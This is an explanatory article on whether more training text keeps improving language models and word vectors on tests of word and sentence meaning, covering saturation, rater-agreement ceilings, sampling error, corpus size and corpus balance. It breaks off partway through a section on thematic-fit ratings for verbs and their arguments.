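# Does more training text keep improving language models on tests of meaning? The evidence for saturation points

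## What does it mean for learning from text to saturate?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict each next piece of text in a large body of writing, called a corpus. More text and a larger model usually improve its predictions, and its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language tend to rise too. On some tests, though, scores stop rising even as the corpus grows, and on a few they fall. Researchers then say that the model has saturated, but they use the word for several different situations.

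### The basic vocabulary

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, so "saturation" might become "satur" and "ation". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it whose count is the usual measure of its size. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the tokens of the corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, for instance through instruction tuning (practice on requests paired with good answers) or reinforcement learning (reward for outputs that score well). *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a small current model with 7.39 billion parameters that went through about 4.2 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 600 billion tokens of "mid-training" on denser material, then post-training.

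At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is easier to interpret. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely candidates. Lower values are better for both measures, which are mainly informative on held-out text that the model did not see in training.

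### Three things that "more data" can mean

If a corpus has *U* distinct tokens and training goes through it *R* times (each pass is an epoch), the model processes *D* = *R* × *U* tokens. Training splits these tokens into batches and updates the model's parameters once per batch. Each update is a training step. *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) released a widely used family of open models with checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) reports that every Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, which is about 2.1 million tokens a step and 300 billion in total. When a chart is labelled in steps, readers need the batch size to work out how much text the model saw.

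Repeated text improves a model less than new text does, but at first the difference is small. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. The benefit of further repetition fell quickly after about 16 passes. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures how much fresh text would have brought the same improvement as the repeated text. A token on its second pass helped 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token helped half as much as a fresh one after four or five passes when the whole run used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it used 300.

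Past some point, further passes over the same text made the loss worse. With the corpus held fixed, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. So a curve that flattens as total tokens increase may only mean that the run has exhausted its corpus, and it is little evidence of what new text would have done.

### How a test of meaning turns into a number

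A semantic benchmark is a fixed test of word or sentence meaning, scored against human ratings or agreed answers. One widely used benchmark, *SimLex-999* (2014), contains 999 word pairs. 500 Americans used a slider from 0 to 6 to rate how similar the two words in a pair were, and about 50 people rated each pair. They were told that related things need not be similar. A car and a tyre, for example, belong together but are different kinds of thing. A model's output is compared with the average ratings, which are called human norms.

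The comparison usually takes the form of a Spearman correlation, which looks only at order. Here are five invented pairs, with invented scores from a model that rates similarity between 0 and 1:

| Word pair | Human rating | Human rank | Model score | Model rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa / couch | 5.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1 |
| lemon / lime | 4.6 | 2 | 0.74 | 3 | 1 |
| doctor / hospital | 2.1 | 3 | 0.84 | 1 | 4 |
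| river / bridge | 1.4 | 4 | 0.52 | 4 | 0 |
| carpet / justice | 0.2 | 5 | 0.09 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With *n* pairs and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. It would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly and −1 if one were the reverse of the other. All of the disagreement comes from the pair of doctor and hospital. The model ranks it first because the two words often appear together in text, while people rank it lower because one is a person and the other a building.

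### The shapes a learning curve can take

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as performance on new examples plotted against the amount of training data, and distinguishes it from a training curve, which follows a single run through its steps. Strictly, a learning curve requires a separate run for each amount of data. This is expensive with large models, so many researchers test checkpoints from a single run instead. If that run passes through the data only once, every step uses new text and the two curves are close. A checkpoint from the middle of the run still looks slightly worse than a model whose run was meant to stop there, because developers shrink the size of the updates towards the end of a run, which itself improves the model.

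The most common shape is a steady gain for each tenfold increase in data, which is also the shape most easily mistaken for a plateau. Suppose a score is 50 at 1 million words, 54 at 10 million, 58 at 100 million and 62 at 1 billion. On a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, these points lie on a straight line. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres wide, the curve reaches 58 within the first centimetre, then climbs only 4 points over the other nine and looks nearly flat. Learning has not saturated, but each further gain takes ten times as much text as the last. Viering and Loog point out that a logarithmic fit to a score with a maximum must eventually break.

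Real curves often flatten even on the logarithmic axis. *q0* (2026) reports the average accuracy of a small reference model on three sets of questions about everyday physics and science. Going from 100 to 200 million tokens added 13.0 points, and the next three doublings added 7.6, 4.3 and 2.4. Between 1.0 and 1.2 billion tokens, the average fell from 64.32% to 64.29%. A study that ended there could have reported a saturation point, but by 2 billion tokens the average had risen to 67.55%.

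A true plateau is flat on both kinds of axis, but performance may still improve later. In grokking, a network makes no progress for a long time and then abruptly starts to answer new examples almost without error. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) puts this wait at up to a hundred or a thousand times the length of the first phase of learning.

Accuracy sometimes rises and then falls as training continues. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) compared the best and final checkpoints of the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 40.3% to 38% on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage. Viering and Loog describe simple classifiers whose accuracy instead falls and then rises with more training examples, with errors peaking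 when the number of examples is close to the number of measurements describing each one.

A saturation point is the amount of data beyond which a given model's score on a given test no longer rises measurably. The point may move or disappear if the model or the test changes. Godey and colleagues use "saturation" more narrowly, for a late drop followed by a plateau. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) apply the term to tests, calling a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. By that standard, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined are saturated. Such a benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, but this doesn't show whether any of them would learn more from more text.

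### What to rule out before calling a plateau saturation

#### A ceiling in the test

People disagree about how similar two words are, and their disagreement limits what a model can score. The limit depends on how agreement is measured. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which extends the SimLex design to other languages, uses both the average correlation between two raters and the correlation between one rater and the average of all the others. The second is higher because averaging cancels individual quirks. On WordSim-353, an older set of 353 word pairs, the two figures are 0.61 and 0.756. On *SimLex-999*, the average correlation between two raters is 0.67.

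The ceiling is well above that 0.67, though many people read that figure as the limit. Models are scored against the average of dozens of raters, which is far steadier than any one rater's judgments. If disagreements are random and independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters who correlate at *r* as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At least 36 raters remained for every SimLex pair after exclusions, so the reliability is about 0.99, and a model that matched the shared judgment perfectly could score about that much. A single typical person would score about 0.81. By the same reasoning, one person should score a little under 0.78 on WordSim-353, near the 0.756 observed.

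The assumption that raters disagree at random can fail. If half of them take "similar" to mean "related", the average rating reflects neither group's view, and the formula's estimate is too high. But a plateau at 0.67 on SimLex needs an explanation other than noisy raters.

A model can pass the agreement figure and still be worse than a person. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation* (2016) notes that the best models of the time had reached the agreement ceiling on most of these sets, even though a quick look at their output would show that they were inferior to humans. On tests with an answer key, the ceiling comes from wrong answers in the key and ambiguous questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) acknowledges this limit, although the curves it fits assume that perfect accuracy is possible. If 5% of the answers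 in the key are wrong, a flawless model scores about 95%.

#### Too few test items

A test contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so scores on it have sampling error. For a correlation of 0.60 on 400 word pairs, the usual method of calculating a 95% interval starts with the Fisher transformation, *z* = artanh(*r*), which makes the error roughly symmetrical and gives *z* = 0.693. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends this method for rank correlations. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* (Tabatabai, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) gives the variance of *z* as (1 + 0.5*r*²)/(*n* − 3), so the standard error is √(1.18/397) = 0.055. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 0.586 and 0.800, which transform back to a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.66. With 40 pairs, the interval would be 0.33 to 0.78.

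If a study reports 0.60 at one billion words and 0.62 at ten billion, those two scores alone therefore can't establish a gain or a plateau. Comparing the two models item by item gives stronger evidence. Because both are tested on the same items, much of the sampling error cancels, and the difference is often known more precisely than either score. Few studies report sampling error or an item-by-item comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found error bars "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests of language models.

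#### Luck in the training run

Two runs with the same design and corpus still differ, because the parameters start from random values and the text arrives in random order. Biderman and colleagues trained only one copy of each Pythia model, since 25 copies of each would have cost about $10 million. Van der Wal and colleagues later provided ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy was mostly stable, with only two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in loss. However, runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

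Researchers with only one training run can compare a supposed plateau or dip with the variation in scores between the last few checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that this variation closely tracks the variation between runs with different starting values (*R*² = 0.82) and different data orders (0.86). If the plateau or dip is no larger than the variation between checkpoints, noise is enough to explain it.

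#### A model too small for the data

A small model may stop improving on text that a larger one can still learn from. Godey and colleagues proposed a mechanism to explain why the small Pythia models got worse late in training. A model summarizes the context so far as a list of *d* numbers, which its last layer turns into scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens. When *d* is small, the layer can produce only a limited range of score patterns, which seems too narrow for natural language. When the researchers capped the rank of the last layer (roughly, the number of independent patterns it can express) in several pretrained models, performance dropped noticeably at ranks below about 1,000, whatever the size of the rest of the model.

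The diagnosis has not held up well. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) built a 14-million-parameter model that matches the smallest Pythia except that attention runs in sequence with the next layer instead of in parallel. Under the same training, its performance did not decline late in training, and the effective rank of its last layer did not collapse. In another version, trained on less text in smaller batches, that rank was much lower, yet performance still did not decline. They suspect that the parallel arrangement causes the decline but have not shown it. Small size, then, does not guarantee a late decline. The direct test is to train a larger model on the same text. If its score keeps rising, the plateau was a limit of the smaller model.

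#### A poor way of asking

A model can hold information that a test fails to draw out. To test whether a model can tell which of two sentences is better formed, one can ask it in words or measure which sentence it finds more probable. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods and found that asking generally gave worse results. They conclude that a failed prompt doesn't prove the knowledge is missing. Producing an answer is also harder than choosing between fixed options, and according to *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), such extra demands affect small models most. Scores from prompted answers may therefore stay flat while a model's knowledge is still growing. They may also jump when a model becomes able to follow the question, even if it had known the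 answer for some time.

### Near and far from the training objective

Even if a plateau survives all these checks, its meaning depends on how much the test differs from the training task. Held-out perplexity on text from the same source measures performance on the training task itself. LAMBADA is close to that task, since the model again predicts the next word. Exam questions are further from it, and similarity ratings are further still.

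The theory behind learning curves mostly covers tests that resemble the training data. In Viering and Loog's definition, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and even then more data is not certain to improve performance. When the distributions differ, there is less reason to expect improvement. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a related problem, in which longer pretraining can leave a model worse after it has been adapted to a new task. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the damage is greatest when the new task is poorly aligned with the pretraining task.

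The invented table shows the gap for word similarity. Pretraining rewards a model for guessing which words occur near which others, never for ranking "lemon" and "lime" above "doctor" and "hospital". In most corpora, "doctor" and "hospital" will keep occurring together however much text the developers add. More of the same text makes the model's estimate of that pattern more exact, but it doesn't change how similar the raters think the two words are.

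## How much text do word vectors need to match human similarity ratings?

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. Software computes the list from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words with similar contexts get similar lists. Before today's language models, word vectors were the usual way to represent meaning in language software. Training them takes little computation, so researchers could train a new set for each amount of text. Studies from the 2010s therefore contain true learning curves, which are rare for large language models.

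### From text to vectors to a score

The oldest method starts with counting. A program goes through the corpus word by word and records which other words occur within a fixed window, say two words to either side. This produces a large table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Raw counts make poor vectors, because "the" occurs near almost everything. A common remedy is to replace each count with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

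PMI(*a*, *b*) = log(*f*(*ab*) × *T* / (*f*(*a*) × *f*(*b*)))

Here *f*(*ab*) is the number of times the two words occur together, *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are their separate counts, and *T* is the number of tokens in the corpus. For example, if "violin" occurs 200 times in a million tokens and "orchestra" 500 times, we would expect them to occur together 200 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 times by chance. If they actually occur together 12 times, the ratio of observed to expected is 120, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 4.8. Many programs set negative values to zero, which gives positive PMI, or PPMI.

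Each row of the table is now a usable vector, but it is very long and most of its entries are zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD) shortens the vectors by replacing the table's columns with a few hundred new ones, each a weighted mixture of the old ones, that together preserve as much of the table as possible. This also brings out indirect links between words. "Overweight" and "corpulent" seldom appear in the same passage, but they occur near many of the same words, so their shortened vectors are close together.

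Other methods learn by prediction. The skip-gram model starts with a random vector for every word, then adjusts the vectors so that, given a word, it assigns high probability to the words that occur around it. The related CBOW (continuous bag of words) model predicts a word from its neighbours. The word2vec software package includes both.

A third well-known method, GloVe, counts how often words occur near each other, then fits vectors to the logarithms of those counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, show how much information about meaning the counts already contain. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam" as near "ice". "Water", which relates to both, and "fashion", which relates to neither, had ratios close to 1. The paper also shows that skip-gram's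 training objective depends on the corpus only through its co-occurrence counts. So for both counting and prediction methods, more text of the same kind mainly makes the counts more precise and fills in missing counts for rare words.

Researchers usually compare two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the two lengths. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) point the same way and have a cosine of 1, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 6/10 = 0.6. Researchers then calculate the Spearman correlation between the cosines and the human ratings.

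SimLex-999 measures only similarity, while MEN, a set of 3,000 word pairs, measures relatedness, so "coffee" and "cup" can score high in MEN. WordSim-353 mixes the two. Vectors built from shared contexts capture relatedness better than similarity. They do especially badly on opposites because words like "hot" and "cold" fit into the same sentences and get a high cosine, although people rate them as dissimilar.

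### How far method can replace data

One early success needed only 4.6 million words of text, taken from an encyclopedia for young students. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each passage instead of using a narrow window. Their table covered 60,768 different words and 30,473 passages, averaging 151 words each, and they used SVD to reduce it to about 300 dimensions. They tested the vectors on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, each asking for the closest of four words. The vectors got 64.4% right, close to the 64.5% average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

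The score depended mostly on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was 52.5% with about 300 dimensions, 13% with two or three, and 16% with no compression. A better choice of dimensions therefore roughly tripled the number of words learned from the same text. Landauer and Dumais chose the number by trying many and comparing their test scores, which they admit takes some advantage of chance. But scores were near the maximum over a fairly broad range around 300, so luck can't account for much of the effect.

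A later experiment in *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models* (Sahlgren and Lenci, 2016) produced lower TOEFL scores than the encyclopedia model's 64%. It also applied SVD and kept the leading dimensions (200 of them), but it used web pages and a window of two words to either side. The model answered 38.75% of the questions correctly with 10 million words of text and 56.25% with a billion. The gap between 56.25% and 64% may be chance, because the test has only 80 questions and the 95% margin on a score of 64% is about 10 points either way. Still, more than 200 times as much text as the encyclopedia did not produce a better score. The encyclopedia was written to explain words, and its passages gave each word a much wider context. Either could have helped, but we can't tell which did from these two studies.

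### From a million words to a billion

To vary the amount of text but not its source, Sahlgren and Lenci trained seven kinds of model on the first 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of ukWaC, a corpus of web pages. They tested the models on SimLex, MEN, the TOEFL questions, a second set of synonym questions, and Rare Words, a set of similarity ratings for uncommon words. The table gives the correlations with human ratings for four of the models on two of the tests. "Inverted SVD" drops the 200 strongest dimensions and keeps the next 2,800.

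| Model | Test | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | SimLex | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Skip-gram | MEN | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| CBOW | SimLex | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| CBOW | MEN | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| PPMI | SimLex | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| PPMI | MEN | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Inverted SVD | SimLex | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
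| Inverted SVD | MEN | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The two prediction models gained most from more data. Averaged over all five tests, skip-gram scored 8 out of 100 at 1 million words, against 15 for inverted SVD. Inverted SVD still led by about 4 points at 100 million words, but skip-gram was slightly ahead at 1 billion, 55 to 54. A comparison at only one size could therefore have favored either model. The billion-word comparison is also slightly unfair to SVD, because Sahlgren and Lenci had to cut the table to 50,000 columns to make it computable, and they note that this hurt the compressed models.

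The last tenfold increase in text improved relatedness scores much more than similarity scores. All seven models gained more on MEN than on SimLex, with average gains of 0.08 and 0.03. The gap was wider for skip-gram, which gained 0.14 on MEN and 0.01 on SimLex. With 999 pairs, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.47, so the SimLex gain is too small to distinguish from zero. By the working definition, skip-gram reached saturation on SimLex at around 100 million words, while it was still improving quickly on MEN.

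The best SimLex score was 0.45, at a billion words, far below the 0.81 expected of a typical single rater. Even if inverted SVD kept gaining 0.038 with every tenfold increase in text, it would need nine or ten more such increases to reach 0.81, or several billion billion words in total.

A model's score on a test can also level off while the model is still learning about words that the test leaves out. Sahlgren and Lenci divided the test words into thirds by how often they occur in the billion-word sample. The least common word in the top third was "organism", with 16,830 occurrences, and the most common in the bottom third was "boardwalk", with 728. Across the tests, skip-gram averaged 69 out of 100 on pairs of frequent words and 19 on pairs of rare words. CBOW did best on the rare pairs, with 27. Inverted SVD did worst on them, with 11, although it was the best model on words of medium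 frequency. Sahlgren and Lenci suspect that the dimensions inverted SVD discards matter most for rare words, and when they discarded only 100, its score rose to 17.

A word that occurs 700 times in a billion words occurs only about 70 times in 100 million, so its vector can still improve a lot with a larger corpus. Increasing the corpus from 100 million to 1 billion words left skip-gram's correlation flat on SimLex but doubled it on Rare Words, from 0.12 to 0.25.

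### A small balanced corpus against a large one

The ukWaC samples all came from the web, so they don't show whether better-chosen text would give better results for its size. In *Size vs. structure in training corpora for word embedding models*, Kutuzov and Kunilovskaya (2018) compared two Russian corpora. The Russian National Corpus has about 200 million words of text that linguists selected to represent the language in a balanced way. Araneum Russicum Maximum has about 10 billion words collected from the web. They trained 600-dimensional skip-gram models on both and tested them on a Russian version of SimLex.

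The web model scored 0.425 when trained on all of its text, while the balanced model scored 0.432 with a fiftieth as much. When both had about 200 million words, the web model scored 0.41 and the balanced model 0.43. Going from 200 million to 10 billion web words added only about 0.015, and the full web model also used a stricter cut-off for rare words.

Both learning curves rose steeply up to about 30 million words and much more slowly after that. They dipped near 110 million, then recovered over the next 20 million. Kutuzov and Kunilovskaya conclude that similarity scores had almost stopped improving by 100 million words, which agrees well with the English skip-gram result. On a translated set of related pairs, scores seemed to keep rising past that point, and the full web model scored higher, 0.63 to 0.59.

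The balanced corpus's lead is less certain than the plateau. A difference of 0.02 is within the sampling error of either score. A lucky training run probably doesn't explain the lead, because the balanced corpus scored higher at every size, starting with a gap of 0.05 at 10 million words. But all the models were tested on the same word pairs, and if those pairs happened to favor the balanced corpus, they would have done so at every size. The researchers also found 18 repeated pairs in the Russian test, some with conflicting ratings, and one pair that consisted of "finger" and "finger". On a corrected version with 965 pairs, the balanced corpus still led by 0.426 to 0.415.

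The web corpus also did better on a translated subset of WordSim-353 that contains only similar pairs, which complicates the contrast between similarity and relatedness. It scored 0.78 to the balanced corpus's 0.74, and its lead was more consistent than on any other test. Kutuzov and Kunilovskaya suggest that more data helps a model rank similar pairs among themselves, or related pairs among themselves, and that the balanced corpus has the advantage only when a test mixes the two kinds and the model must rate "coffee" and "americano" as more similar than "coffee" and "cup". They still describe the result as unexplained. Their list of errors gives the idea some support, because among the pairs on which the two models differed most, the web model more often overrated related pairs and opposites, including "employer" and "employee".

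The choice of corpus mattered in English as well. Pennington and colleagues tested GloVe on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" The software subtracts the vector for Athens from the one for Greece, adds the one for Berlin, and picks the word with the nearest vector. Vectors trained on 1 or 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia did better on these semantic questions than vectors trained on Gigaword, a news archive of 4.3 billion tokens. Many of the questions concern cities and countries, and Wikipedia has an article on nearly all of them.

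On syntactic questions, such as "dance is to dancing as fly is to what?", every larger corpus did better than the last. These are the percentages correct for the three corpora whose exact scores the paper gives:

| Corpus | Tokens | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.6 billion | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Wikipedia and Gigaword | 6 billion | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| Web pages | 42 billion | 81.9 | 69.3 |

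Adding the news archive to Wikipedia lowered the semantic score by 3.4 points and raised the syntactic score by 5.5. The web corpus scored highest on both, but its semantic score was 1.1 points above Wikipedia's with 26 times as much text. Verb endings look much the same in any well-edited English, so more of almost any text helps with them, but learning facts about capitals requires text about those capitals.

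### Hundreds of billions of words

The strongest evidence that more text in itself helps comes from a test on verbs. In *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from Common Crawl*, Panchenko, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) built DepCC, a corpus of 252 billion tokens of English web text. They used software to mark the grammatical links in each sentence, such as which noun is the object of which verb. They then built word vectors from counts of these links instead of counts of neighbouring words, and tested them on SimVerb-3500, which has similarity ratings for 3,500 pairs of verbs.

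The same method produced correlations of 0.283 with Wikipedia, 0.376 with Wikipedia combined with ukWaC and Gigaword, and 0.404 with DepCC. The DepCC score was higher than that of any earlier published model in the comparison, and the paper attributes this to the size of the corpus.

Most of the gain came before the corpus got very large. By the paper's counts, Wikipedia has 2.9 billion tokens and the combination has about 6.6 billion, so the first step a little more than doubled the text and added 0.093. The second step multiplied the text by 38 and added 0.028. The first step also brought in news and general web pages, and variety may have mattered as much as volume.

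The number of links kept for each verb had nearly as large an effect. The researchers kept only the most informative links, and when they kept more, the DepCC score fell to 0.382, barely above that of the three smaller corpora. On the 222 verb pairs in SimLex, the scores went from 0.268 to 0.183 to 0.292, too erratic on so few pairs to show a trend. A larger corpus probably still helped with verbs at this scale, but only by about 0.02 for each tenfold increase in size.

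GloVe's similarity results were more favourable to larger training sets. When Pennington and colleagues increased the training text from 6 billion tokens to 42 billion, scores rose on all five of their similarity tests, including from 0.66 to 0.76 on WordSim-353 and from 0.38 to 0.48 on Rare Words. The five did not include SimLex, the test that most strictly separates similarity from relatedness.

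With more text, a simpler model that applied SVD to the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts improved on WordSim-353 from 0.66 to 0.74, but its analogy score dropped from 60.1% to 49.2%. Pennington and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs to give rare, noisy co-occurrences less weight, as GloVe does. GloVe improved when trained on the same text, so the drop was due to the simpler model.

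A decade later, GloVe itself got worse on tests of similarity. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained it on newer text to bring its vocabulary up to date. One new set used Wikipedia and Gigaword again, now with 11.9 billion tokens because Wikipedia had doubled and the researchers included Gigaword twice. The other used 220 billion tokens from Dolma, a collection of web pages, Reddit posts and books. These are the correlations for vectors with 300 dimensions:

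| Training text | Tokens | SimLex | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and Gigaword, 2014 | 6 billion | 0.371 | 0.737 | 0.544 |
| Wikipedia and Gigaword, 2024 | 11.9 billion | 0.338 | 0.690 | 0.486 |
| Dolma, 2024 | 220 billion | 0.270 | 0.651 | 0.470 |

The drop on SimLex from the first row to the last is much larger than sampling error. The smaller drop from 2014 to 2024 is less certain, but Carlson and colleagues also made vectors with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. The newer vectors scored lower on all three tests at every size. Opposites accounted for much of the error. For the Dolma vectors, the ten worst errors on SimLex were all pairs of opposites or near-opposites, such as "agree" and "argue", that the model scored as similar.

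The new vectors were not worse in general. The Dolma vectors did best in software that finds names of people, places and organisations in news from 2023, scoring 86.2 against 84.5 for the 2014 vectors, which had no entry for "covid".

These three rows are not a learning curve, because the kind of text changed along with the amount. Reddit alone supplied nearly a third of the Dolma tokens. Web text in general is unlikely to be the problem, since GloVe's scores had improved with 42 billion tokens of it in 2014. The scoring also differed between the two papers. For 300-dimensional GloVe vectors from the 6-billion-token corpus, the 2014 paper reports 0.66 on WordSim-353 and the 2025 paper reports 0.54, probably because the earlier researchers rescaled every dimension before taking cosines. That gap is larger than most of the differences between corpora, so joining scores from different papers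 into one curve can easily produce a false plateau or decline.

### From words to sentences

Current language models also produce vectors, for whole sentences as well as words. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) tested nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the numbers in each model's last layer to get a sentence vector, then compared the cosine between the two vectors in each pair with human similarity ratings, using nine sets of sentence pairs. Larger models generally matched the ratings slightly less well than smaller ones, although they did better on questions about science and facts.

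This comparison varies the size of the model, so it can't locate a saturation point for text. It may not show a real loss of meaning either. Zhang and colleagues point out that larger models may hold more of the relevant information in their middle layers, which their method ignores. (Related work on how language models judge single concepts raises the same doubt.)

Their main experiment also compares the effect of the training method with that of more data. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next word, so "attached" counts as an error where the text has "placed". Zhang and colleagues trained the nine models further on about 2 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and rewarded them for predicting any of up to ten words that would fit with the same meaning. Agreement with human ratings rose, and it rose more when the new reward had more weight. Ordinary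 training had less effect, both on the same text and on a version five times as large with synonyms swapped into the sentences.

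## Why did a model of verbs and their arguments get worse with more data?

Similarity tests compare two words of the same kind, such as two nouns or two verbs. Readers also need to know how nouns and verbs go together. For example, "the deer shot" is an odd way to begin a sentence because deer are usually what hunters shoot. Thematic fit is how well a noun suits a role in the event a verb names. The usual roles are the agent (who performs the action), the patient (whom or what it affects), the instrument, and the location. A noun that fills one of these roles is an argument of the verb.

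On one set of thematic-fit ratings, a small neural network scored 0.56 after training on a tenth of its corpus and 0.37 after training on four tenths. GloVe also did worse on some larger and newer corpora, but the kind of text changed along with the amount. The network's training sets were all random samples of the same corpus, so a change in the kind of text can't explain its drop.

### Asking people who does what to whom

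Psychologists first collected such ratings to study reading. McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus (1998), in *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit*, examined sentences like "The crook arrested by the detective was guilty of taking bribes". The first three words could also begin a sentence about a crook who arrests someone. Students completed fragments of these sentences. They treated the noun as the patient (the one acted on) in 22% of completions when it made a good patient, as in "The crook arrested", but in only 1% after fragments like "The cop arrested".

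To measure thematic fit, the researchers asked 36 people how common it is for a crook, a cop and others to arrest someone, and how common it is for someone to arrest them. They answered on a scale from 1 (very uncommon) to 7 (very common). On the same scale, a hunter scored 6.9 as the agent of "shoot" and 2.8 as its patient, while a deer scored 1.0 and 6.4.

Ordinary word vectors don't capture this pattern, because "hunter" and "deer" both occur often near "shoot". In *Flexible, Corpus-Based Modelling of Human Plausibility Judgements*, Padó, Padó and Erk (2007) found that they could reliably tell such words apart only when their vectors counted a noun's appearances as subject and as object separately.

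Other researchers have since collected ratings for more roles and more kinds of words. Sayeed, Greenberg and Demberg (2016), in *Thematic fit evaluation*, describe how most of the sets came about. Each usually goes by the name of its first author:

| Ratings | Size | Source of the items | Task for the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 1,444 verb–noun pairs with an agent or patient role | Several reading studies with different selection rules | How common is it for this noun to do this, or to have it done to it? |
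| Padó | 414 verb–noun pairs with an agent or patient role | The most frequent subjects and objects of 18 verbs in two corpora | The same question, with about 21 ratings per item |
| Ferretti | 248 instruments and 274 locations | Verbs paired with tools and places | How common is it to use this tool, or to do this here? |
| Greenberg | 720 verb–patient pairs | Frequent and rare nouns, verbs with one or several meanings | Agree or disagree that "cream is something that is whipped" |
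| Bicknell | 64 events | Hand-written for a study of brain responses | None: each event has a fitting and an unfitting patient |

In the Bicknell test, which patient fits best depends on the agent as well as the verb. For example, a journalist is more likely to check spelling, and a mechanic to check brakes. A model scores a point when it prefers the fitting patient, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5. Scores on the other sets are Spearman correlations.

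Greenberg and colleagues changed the question in their ratings because they thought "how common" would lead people to judge frequency rather than plausibility. For example, a sword is a plausible thing to cut a cake with, even if hardly anyone uses one.

The Padó items are also unusual in that most of their nouns are common words, so any large corpus will contain many examples of them. This is because the researchers took each verb's three most frequent subjects and three most frequent objects from the Penn Treebank, which contains *Wall Street Journal* articles, and did the same with FrameNet, a collection of sentences that linguists have labelled with roles. One of the questions was how common it is for an analyst to tell something. The McRae ratings include more rare words.

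### Testing a network on ratings it never trained on

A few thousand ratings are too few to both train and test a network, so researchers train it on a related task for which software can label unlimited text. The two main studies use a corpus of 78 million sentences from the ukWaC web pages and the British National Corpus, a collection of varied British text. A program called a semantic role labeller finds the verbs in each sentence and marks which words play which role. The researchers then keep only the main word of each phrase, so "I cut the cake with a knife" becomes an event with the verb "cut", the agent "I", the patient "cake" and the manner "knife".

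The network trains on two tasks. In role prediction, it receives a verb and a noun, sometimes with other participants, and predicts the noun's role. In word prediction, it receives the verb and a role and predicts the noun. The network multiplies each word's vector by the vector for its role, adjusts the results and averages them into a single vector for the event so far. It then uses this vector and the role to be filled to calculate a probability for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary.

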